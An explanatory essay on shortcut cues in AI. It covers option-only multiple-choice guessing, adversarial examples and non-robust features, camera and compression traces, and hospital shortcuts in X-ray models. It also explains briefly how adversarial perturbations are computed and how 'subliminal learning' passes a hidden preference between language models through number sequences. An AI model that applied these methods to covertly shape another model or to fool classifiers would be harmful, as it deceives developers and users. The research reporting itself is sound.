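The models might have memorised the test items and their answers during training. To check, the researchers showed them each question with the right answer in all four positions, with four blank options, or with no options at all. The models could reliably name the right letter only if they remembered it. Their scores were almost never above the baseline, and then only barely, so they probably had not memorised complete items. But these tests would not detect a model that remembered the wording of the right answer without its letter, and that memory would still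 help it when it saw the options alone.

**Choice dynamics.** A model might favour certain answers in themselves, such as options that contain "always", or it might compare the options with each other. If three numbers are odd and one is even, for example, the even one stands out. To separate these strategies, the researchers showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They then converted its four verdicts into a score:

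- if it called nothing true, it got 0.25, the same as for guessing;
- if it rejected the right answer but accepted another, it got 0;
- if it accepted the right answer, it got 1 divided by the number of options it accepted.

A model that accepted the right answer and one other would get 0.5. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw the options together, so they were probably comparing them. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with the options one at a time. HellaSwag's right answers come from human writers and its wrong ones from a language model, so a difference in style may reveal whether a single option is right.

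A model might infer the question from the answer options. The researchers prompted each model to write a question for the options and then, in a separate step, to answer it. The scores were close to those for the options alone, and in 11 of 12 cases they were higher than when the model answered a random question with the same options. On ARC, the researchers examined 50 cases in which Llama 2 had reached the right answer this way. Its question was answerable in 43 of them, and in 42% of those it had the same meaning as the original. For example, given the options "carbon deposits", "volcanic materials", "strike-slip faults" and "bowl-shaped craters", it wrote a question about the results of an asteroid impact.

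The two methods often succeeded on different items (average kappa 0.32). Balepur and colleagues therefore conclude that question inference explains only some of the success, and that artifacts may explain much of the rest. They also trained an older model, T5, on the options alone. It stayed close to the baseline on ARC, where it had little knowledge to draw on, but reached 72.1% on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag options must therefore contain strong patterns that a model can learn from the dataset itself.

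Models have become better at answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that a model trained on only the answer options scored 38% on school science questions, which its developers took as a sign that the questions were necessary. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.7% when given only the options from ARC. The question sets may differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

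### What reasoning models write

The 2025 study tested 12 models, most of them much stronger than the 2024 ones, on three benchmarks: ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Each model answered with and without first writing out its reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw complete questions, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. Making three of the models reason for longer barely changed their accuracy with the options alone.

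The written reasoning offers a possible view of the cues. Balepur and colleagues examined 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC options from three of the most successful models, and sorted the strategies into five kinds:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Needing energy to survive is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding patterns among the options | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
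| Inferring the question | It is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

They regard only the last as clearly bypassing the skills that the questions are meant to test. On ARC, shallow cues were more common in unsuccessful attempts than successful ones, but on MMLU no strategy reliably predicted success or failure. When a model inferred a question and then chose the right answer, the inferred question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%.

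The higher figures do not prove that the models reached the answer by inferring the question. A model that already favoured the right option, perhaps because it remembered the item, could have written a question to fit it. None of the inferred questions was identical to the original, but the researchers say they cannot rule out leaked test items.

The researchers checked in three ways whether the reasoning was informative. The models usually chose the same option with and without it. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had chosen. The researchers also altered the options in 42 questions, for example by repeating the right answer or inserting "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched to another answer.

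These results show that the reasoning usually fits the answer, but so would an explanation invented afterwards. Repeated answers and bananas are also conspicuous, and these checks would not reveal a model's slight preference for the wording typical of right answers. Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the reasoning as "soft evidence".

### People guess too

A score above chance would be less suspicious if people could achieve it too, but researchers have seldom checked. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, checked this for reading comprehension. They gave people four-option questions without the passage and paid a bonus for each right answer. Half of the questions came from RACE, a large collection of English exam questions, and half from OneStopQA, a test they had designed to be hard to guess. They also trained RoBERTa to answer the same kinds of question without the passage.

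| Test | Visible part | Guessing or commonest answer | Best model result | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Hypothesis | 34% | 70% | Not measured |
| Niven and Kao's arguments | Warrants | 50% | 71% | Not measured |
| RACE | Question and options | 25% | 47% | 39% |
| OneStopQA | Question and options | 25% | 37% | 32% |
| ARC | Options | about 25% | 56% | Not measured |

People also beat chance on both reading tests without the passage. This doesn't show that they cannot read or that they ignore the passage when they have it. RoBERTa did better than people, but it had trained on tens of thousands of questions, while each participant had two practice questions before answering four.

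The questions that both RoBERTa and people guessed correctly made up 18% of RACE and 12% of OneStopQA, about what one would expect if their successes were unrelated (0.47 × 0.39 = 18% and 0.37 × 0.32 = 12%). So RoBERTa was apparently no more likely to guess a question correctly if people could guess it too. Berzak and colleagues suggest that the model had learned statistical patterns that people find hard to spot. People were more drawn to a type of wrong answer that sounds plausible from general knowledge but has no basis in the passage.

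These results predate the models that write out their reasoning. Balepur and colleagues compared the models' strategies with how students make informed guesses, but did not give people the same options. So we don't know whether people would succeed on the same items as GPT-5, or how far below its 56% they would score.

### Is inferring the question cheating?

Whether a guess is legitimate depends partly on the purpose of the test. Someone who eliminates an option because spiders do not eat grass is using knowledge that a science test is meant to measure. In a reading test, the same kind of knowledge lets the reader skip the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) found that models could answer some reading questions confidently without the passage, partly because they could rule out some wrong options from the question alone. These questions did not test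 reading, although the models used real knowledge to answer them.

Inferring a missing question is harder to classify. It takes knowledge of the subject and abduction, which means reasoning to the best explanation for what one sees. Balepur and colleagues therefore reject the view that success with partial input is always a flaw. Many of these strategies would probably also pass the human-competence criterion, since a competent person would find the facts about spiders relevant once someone pointed them out. Sorting the strategies came close to such a judgment, but the researchers did it themselves, and they judged what the models had written, which may not be what the models used.

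Skillful guessing can still distort a test score. Suppose one model can answer 60% of the questions from knowledge and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. On average, it will score 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. Another model can answer only 40% from knowledge, but it infers the right answer from the options on half of the rest, so it will score 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70%. The second model has a useful skill, but anyone who took the test as a measure of knowledge would overrate it. The skill would not help it answer open questions, which have no options.

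Test writers can remove some of these cues by changing the options. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question about which of four objects best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. This was a single case, and repairing a whole benchmark this way would require finding the cue in each item.

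A more general remedy is to write questions in pairs, as Balepur and colleagues recommended in 2024. In the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, for example, replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer but not the options. As with Niven and Kao's negated claims, a model that does not see the part that changes will on average get at most half of the items right, whether it relies on a messy number or on a clever guess about the question. Such pairs show whether a model uses the question, and nobody has to decide which guesses are legitimate.

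## Are patterns that people cannot perceive real features of the world?

Someone who sees only the options of a multiple-choice question can often work out what gives the answer away, because the cue is in words they can read. Image classifiers can also use patterns that people cannot see. Much of the evidence for this comes from pictures that researchers altered to fool the classifiers.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although people notice no change or none that matters. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reproduces a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labelled correctly. After researchers added a faint pattern of dots, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. To make such a picture, an attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's score for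 a chosen wrong label, then changes the pixels to raise that score. The attacker repeats this while keeping the total change within a limit.

A picture that fools one network often fools others, including networks with a different design, and they often give it the same wrong label. This would be surprising if each network's weaknesses came from memorising accidental details of its own training pictures, as researchers first suspected.

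### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks misclassify slightly altered pictures because they use patterns that people cannot see but that do predict what a picture shows. Different networks find the same patterns, so the same alteration can fool them all.

They define a feature as any rule that turns an input *x* into a number *f*(*x*), such as how furry a picture looks. In a task with two categories, the label *y* is +1 or −1, and they scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

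E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over ordinary pictures. A useful feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over allowed δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even when γ is zero. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90 of 100 pictures. Its correlation is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. If the allowed changes can reverse it in 10 of the pictures where it was right, the correlation falls to (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, and the feature is still robustly useful. If they can reverse it in every picture, the correlation can fall to −1, and a model that relied on this feature alone would misclassify every altered picture.

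Researchers choose which changes to an image a robust feature must withstand, and they normally choose changes too small for people to notice. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends partly on human eyesight. Ordinary training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, because equally useful features of either kind reduce the error equally well.

### Training on labels that look wrong

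To show that non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network that could learn little else. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original pictures.
2. Choose a new label *t* for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule. For example, every cat might become a dog and every dog a frog.
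3. Alter each picture slightly until the classifier gives it the new label. Formally, among all pictures within a small distance ε of the original, find the one with the lowest error for *t*.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the right labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person because, for example, a clear picture of a cat is marked "dog". The researchers also ran the experiment on larger ImageNet photographs in nine categories.

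| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule makes the test harder, because a classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call an ordinary cat a dog and score zero. The classifier scored 43.7%, so it had learned from the invisible alterations, and the same patterns occur in ordinary pictures of the right category.

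In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested another possible explanation for the results with random labels. The new classifier might have picked up faint traces of robust features in the alterations. Goh calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. They cannot easily explain the results with the fixed rule, where the robust features favour the wrong answer.

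Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, sees the experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. He trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it also did well on ordinary test pictures. A trained model's mistakes are not random, so they can pass on some of what it learned from the correct labels. With the fixed rule, however, the new labels depend only on the old ones, so whatever the first classifier passed on must have been in the altered pixels. Wallace's result therefore does not undermine the evidence that those pixels contain useful patterns.

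Some of these patterns may be related to things people can see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they trained networks on pictures in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested these networks on pictures they had rebuilt to contain only robust features.

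Rebuilding a picture requires a network that resists attacks. Adversarial training produces one by training the network on pictures altered in the most damaging way allowed, each with its correct label. The researchers then start from an unrelated picture and adjust its pixels until the network's internal numbers match the ones it produces for the picture they want to rebuild.

If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks would have scored at chance, about 11% for nine categories of animal. Networks trained with random labels scored 24% to 31%, and those trained with a fixed rule scored 22% to 24%. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with a fixed rule scored only 11% to 14%, barely above chance (10%). So the two types of feature overlap, but it is unclear how much.

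### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

The experiment with wrong labels shows that some adversarial examples contain useful features, but not that all of them do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made some that do not. He trained one network as the target and ten others from different random starting values. He then altered each picture to fool the target while keeping the others right:

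minimise *L*(target, altered picture, wrong label) + average of *L*(other network, altered picture, right label)

*L* measures how far a network's output is from the given label. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. These pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Pictures made in the usual way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

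Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with labels shifted by a fixed rule that looks wrong to people, such as calling cats dogs. A classifier trained on the usual adversarial examples got 23.7% of ordinary test pictures right. One trained on his special examples got only 2.5% right. It had learned the shifted labels instead, and its answers matched them 75.9% of the time.

Nakkiran also built a task that had no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Every picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple classifier could solve this task and withstand large changes to the pixels. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing the pixels by 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, then reversed the network's answer on almost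 every test picture. The network had been robust early in training, so its weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their theory, because a new network learned nothing useful from the alterations that did not fool other networks.

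Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned this connection into a measurement. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and training procedure but different random starting values. They then compared the four networks' average output for the original picture with their average output for the altered one:

score = (distance between the outputs for the original and altered pictures) / (average distance between the outputs for ordinary pictures of the two categories)

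They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means that the four networks' probabilities differ as much between the original and altered pictures as between pictures of an ordinary dog and an ordinary cat. A score near zero means that their probabilities barely change, so the attack exploited a bug in one network.

| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1, ordinary network | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1, after adversarial training |
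|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

The smallest attacks mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly use features. The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to form a continuum, but another test also separates them. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial examples, 95.1% of those made in the usual way kept their wrong label, compared with 3.9% of those made by Nakkiran's method. Of the Nakkiran examples, 85.7% went back to the right label.

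The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, training a network to keep working when its internal numbers change slightly reduced the share of bugs among the smallest attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the average change needed to manipulate the features.

### A feature for one kind of learner

So far, all the networks had learned in the same way, from pictures with labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They compared four kinds of learning:

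- supervised learning, which uses labels;
- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match differently altered versions of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of a picture;
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise.

The researchers made one training set with only the robust features of CIFAR-10 and another with only the non-robust ones, as found by supervised networks. They trained networks in all four ways, then trained a simple classifier on the numbers each network produced. To make the results comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of learning reached with ordinary pictures:

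relative usefulness = accuracy with the selected features / accuracy with ordinary pictures

They took the lowest of the four values as the overall result, which was 0.791 for the robust features but only 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues' results, which cover only supervised learning, would give 0.854 for the robust features and 0.823 for the non-robust ones. Similarly, an adversarial example made for one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks with other designs, but it rarely fooled a network that had learned in another way, even if that network had the same design as the first.

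Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning. Their results show that these features are less widely useful than Ilyas and colleagues' experiment suggests, but not that the features are unreal. Training a network to fill in hidden patches does not reward it for keeping a faint pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs but does little to help predict the missing pixels. Taking the lowest of the four values also means that a poor result in one kind of learning can disqualify a feature.

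Even robust features depend on the learner. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures rebuilt from robust features had little resistance to attack. Crawford and colleagues saw a similar drop. Their adversarially trained network got 61.6% of pictures right under attack, while an ordinary network trained on pictures rebuilt from its features got 2.0%. Most of the successful attacks on the second network used features rather than bugs, so it had apparently found new non-robust features in pictures meant to contain none. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset.

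### Traces of cameras and compression

The origin of non-robust features is mostly unknown, but some other invisible cues have a clear physical source. The image encoders described earlier retained information about a picture's camera and compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a link between what pictures show and how people take and process them. In a collection of about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

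In ImageNet, the link between an image's category and its compression is weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.047 in the version with 1,000 categories and 0.067 in a larger version. Even so, across four network designs, networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression traces. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the researchers changed the link themselves to test whether it explained the difference in sensitivity.

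They defined 22 combinations of compression settings and assigned one at random to each category. They then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. Compression was therefore unrelated to category at *p* = 0 and completely determined by it at *p* = 100%.

As *p* rose, the networks retained more information about compression and relied on it more to recognise objects. Their accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training pictures, but fell noticeably on the original test pictures once the link was strong. If the recompressed collection had been split at random into training and test pictures, the networks that relied most on compression would therefore have looked best.

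The networks also became better at detecting resizing, camera makers and lens apertures, although the researchers had linked only compression to the categories. They seem to have learned to use faint pixel patterns in general. When the researchers instead adjusted existing encoders to ignore compression, most also became less sensitive to other traces, and many became better at recognising unusual pictures, such as sketches.

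The same sensitivity is useful for detecting computer-generated pictures, which may show a familiar object but differ from photographs in fine detail. Stojnić and colleagues used the networks trained with strong links between compression and category to label each test picture "real" or "generated", giving it the label of the most similar example. These networks did noticeably better than one trained on the original ImageNet. A compression trace can therefore be useful evidence of how a picture was made, even when it is a spurious cue to whether the picture shows a cow. It could also mislead a detector, for instance if all the real pictures collected were compressed and none of the generated ones were.

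### A preference hidden in numbers

Text can also carry traces that no reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats.

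The numbers contain no mention of cats, but the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher writes. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when researchers excluded from training the digits on which teacher and student would have differed. According to one hypothesis, a model's internal numbers link unrelated words and digits, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. If so, the effect should depend on a shared origin, because a student that started as a copy of the teacher would have the same links. In an unrelated model, the same digits might be linked to something else or to nothing.

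Nief and colleagues found that the transfer also depends on how the student learns. They used a common method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are small tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits its complexity. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly.

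The effect also depended on the text before the question. Qwen's input normally begins with a standard line that gives the model's name and maker. In one experiment, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when this line was present in both training and testing, up from 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the line for testing, the figure was 12.9%. Switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect in the preferences they tested this way.

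Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. Their evidence covers models with public weights, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models. OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models for customers, so LoRA may or may not be responsible there. In any case, "artifact" describes the student's response to the digits. The digits do contain information about the teacher's instruction, although not about cats themselves.

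### Green and grue

Buckner uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why a good record on past data isn't enough reason to trust a pattern, whether or not people can see it. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time *t* or blue after it. If *t* is the start of 2100, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but predict different colours for emeralds found in 2101.

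Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. The date in the definition of "grue" is therefore a poor reason to reject it. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have long used such words successfully, which might be a historical accident.

The definition of a non-robust feature has a similar problem. Nakkiran objects that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary data. For example, a measure of furriness could reverse whenever a certain faint pattern is present, and that pattern might never occur in ordinary photographs. No test on such photographs could distinguish this measure from plain furriness, but an attacker could reverse it by adding the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definitions allow such constructions,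 although their experiments show that networks also use more genuine non-robust features.

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive, so the categories that seem natural are probably a good place to start. Buckner points out that this doesn't show categories that seem unnatural are bad. Quine himself expected sciences to gradually abandon the innate sense of similarity as they matured. Human ancestors never needed to predict how proteins fold, so in that field a network might have a better starting point than a person.

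### Lens flares and birds

People debating adversarial examples often assume that a pattern must be either signal or noise. Buckner adds a third possibility, the processing artifact, which arises when an input interacts with the instrument that processes it. For example, bright light entering a camera can leave rings and streaks on the photograph. This lens flare isn't noise, because it helps predict the position and strength of the light source. But the rings and streaks were not in the scene, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light.

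Buckner gives an example from his own life. While he was living in Germany, flickering sunlight in a certain forest gave him migraines with a jagged pattern across his field of vision. He had these migraines nowhere else during his stay, so the pattern perfectly predicted that he was cycling through the forest on a sunny day, even though it was not part of the forest.

A pattern can be real even if people cannot see it. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may look strongly contrasted to them. The feathers differ in the light they reflect, and a scientist who ignored this might never understand why a mating display succeeds. The non-robust features of image networks could be artifacts, like lens flares, or real features of the world, like the birds' colours.

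The distinction also depends on what someone wants to know. The director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares. They are part of the image he intended, but a viewer who took one for a weapon's beam would misunderstand the scene.

### Tracing the origin

Buckner suggests three ways to investigate whether an unfamiliar pattern is an artifact. One is to find out what produces it. For example, early image generators often left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced this to how the step size in one of the network's operations interacted with the data, and could then reduce the pattern by changing the operation.

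Stojnić and colleagues took this approach in a controlled experiment, where they strengthened a suspected cause and observed a greater effect. Nief and colleagues similarly switched off the correction at one word. The work on non-robust features is less complete. The whiskers in Springer and colleagues' hypothesis would be a natural origin for some of these features. Memorised wrong labels explain the bugs in Nakkiran's black and white pictures, but many useful patterns still have no known source.

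Knowing where a cue comes from helps show where to expect it to fail, which a test score alone would not, but it does not settle whether the cue is valid. A long focal length is linked to football because photographers usually stand far from the players, but this cue would fail on a picture that a player took with a phone.

### Do different methods agree?

The second approach, which sociologists call triangulation, is to study the same question with several methods. If the same pattern appears with each method, it is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. This evidence is stronger when the methods are more independent of each other.

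Suppose a method has an 80% chance of finding a pattern if it is real and a 20% chance if it is an artifact. Suppose also that the two possibilities start out equally likely. After one method finds the pattern, the odds that it is real are 4 to 1. If five methods find it and their errors are unrelated, the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But if all five share the flaw that produces the artifact, each will find the pattern whenever the others do, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many such methods agree.

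Agreement between networks is therefore only as informative as the differences between them.

| What differs between the networks | What agreement would make less likely | Result in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | An accident of one training run | Nakkiran's special examples rarely fooled a new network, while ordinary ones often did |
| Network design | A quirk of one design | Adversarial examples often fooled supervised networks with other designs |
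| Kind of learning | A quirk of learning from labels | Non-robust features were much less useful to some other kinds |
| How the pictures were compressed | An accident of the collection | Networks trained with a strong link to compression did worse without it |

Crawford and colleagues' four additional networks have the same design and training pictures as the attacked one, and differ only in their starting values. Their agreement is good evidence that an attack uses something more general than a bug in one network, which is what the measurement is meant to test. It is much weaker evidence that the pattern is a real feature of the world. If the people who collected the pictures had compressed the cat pictures differently from the dog pictures, all five networks would probably learn to use that difference.

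Different model designs can share a mistake. Stojnić and colleagues compared four designs, and all of them became more sensitive to camera and compression traces when trained on the larger version of ImageNet. Their agreement comes from the data, so adding a fifth design would not help much. A new collection of pictures from other cameras would be a better check.

A pattern can be real even when observers disagree about it. People might all agree that a bird's feathers are dull because they all lack a receptor that the bird has. An instrument that measures the reflected light would settle the question, since it doesn't rely on either kind of eye. People can often guess which label an image network will give an odd picture, so they have something in common with the network, but this does not show that the label is right.

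### Changing the cue and changing the world

Buckner's remaining suggestion is to intervene on the pattern and see whether anything else changes. Taking medicine might have removed the jagged pattern from his vision, but it would not have changed the forest. If a network found an unfamiliar pattern in proteins and scientists could use it to make a protein fold in a particular way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

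This test does not work well for recognising pictures, because changing the evidence does not change its cause, just as lowering a fever does not cure the illness behind it. The alteration to the panda photograph changes the network's answer, but the animal is still a panda. Painting out its black ears would not change the animal either, even though the ears are a good cue.

A more informative test is to change the scene or the camera and see whether the cue changes too. If someone photographs the same cow with two cameras, a cue to the cow should stay the same, while a trace of the camera should change. Stojnić and colleagues used a collection of such photographs to test encoders. Given a picture, the encoder had to find another of the same subject, taken with a different type of camera, among pictures of other subjects. The results depended on which camera had taken those other pictures,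 which should not happen if an encoder responds only to the subject. The effect was larger for networks trained on data in which camera settings and subjects were more closely linked.

The numbers in subliminal learning pass a version of this test. Replacing cats with eagles in the teacher's instruction can change which animal the student prefers, so the instruction has a real effect on the numbers. Yet a student trained by another method may show no sign of that effect. A pattern can therefore reflect a real cause even if only certain learners respond to it.

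Buckner doubts that every real pattern must allow a useful intervention. Scientists in some fields accept a pattern because it holds in many situations, even if nobody can manipulate it. For non-robust features, that would mean testing whether they still predict the label in pictures from cameras, places and collections not used to train the network.

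## What did apparent discoveries in medical data turn out to be?

Testing a medical model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data is similar to testing a cue on new cameras and places. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had done this for neural networks that read X-rays. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained networks to detect pneumonia. A high score would have meant that the networks matched radiologists at a task radiologists already do.

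### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

The usual score for such a model is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

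The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Across the two collections, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. If we pick one X-ray of each kind at random and rank Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones, the order is right in 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of these right. The total is about 86%, and Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 when they ranked the X-rays by hospital alone.

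A network can follow the rule only if it can identify the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

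To test whether the pneumonia networks used this, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
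| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network with the worst score on the usual test did best in Indiana. The researchers varied only the suspected cause, so this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. Each Indiana score is imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. It is also unclear why the pneumonia rates differed so much. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, but its labels also counted X-rays as positive when a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

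Training and using a model at a single hospital might not solve the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

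### COVID-19

During the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks from the same kind of data. The 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays came from scientific papers and web pages, while the 112,120 negative ones came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could therefore label every X-ray correctly by using any consistent difference between the two sources.

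The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays and tested them on the original collection, and again saw a large drop. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so patients whose lungs looked normal did not cause the drop.

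To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues trained another pair of networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in ways that a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the left and right markers and the borders of the image. The researchers then made their own edits to X-rays. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

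DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of it disappeared in new hospitals, and shortcuts may explain part of the rest. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both, the networks could use sex as a shortcut that an outside test would not expose. The researchers did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such shortcuts, so their conclusion is a reasonable inference.

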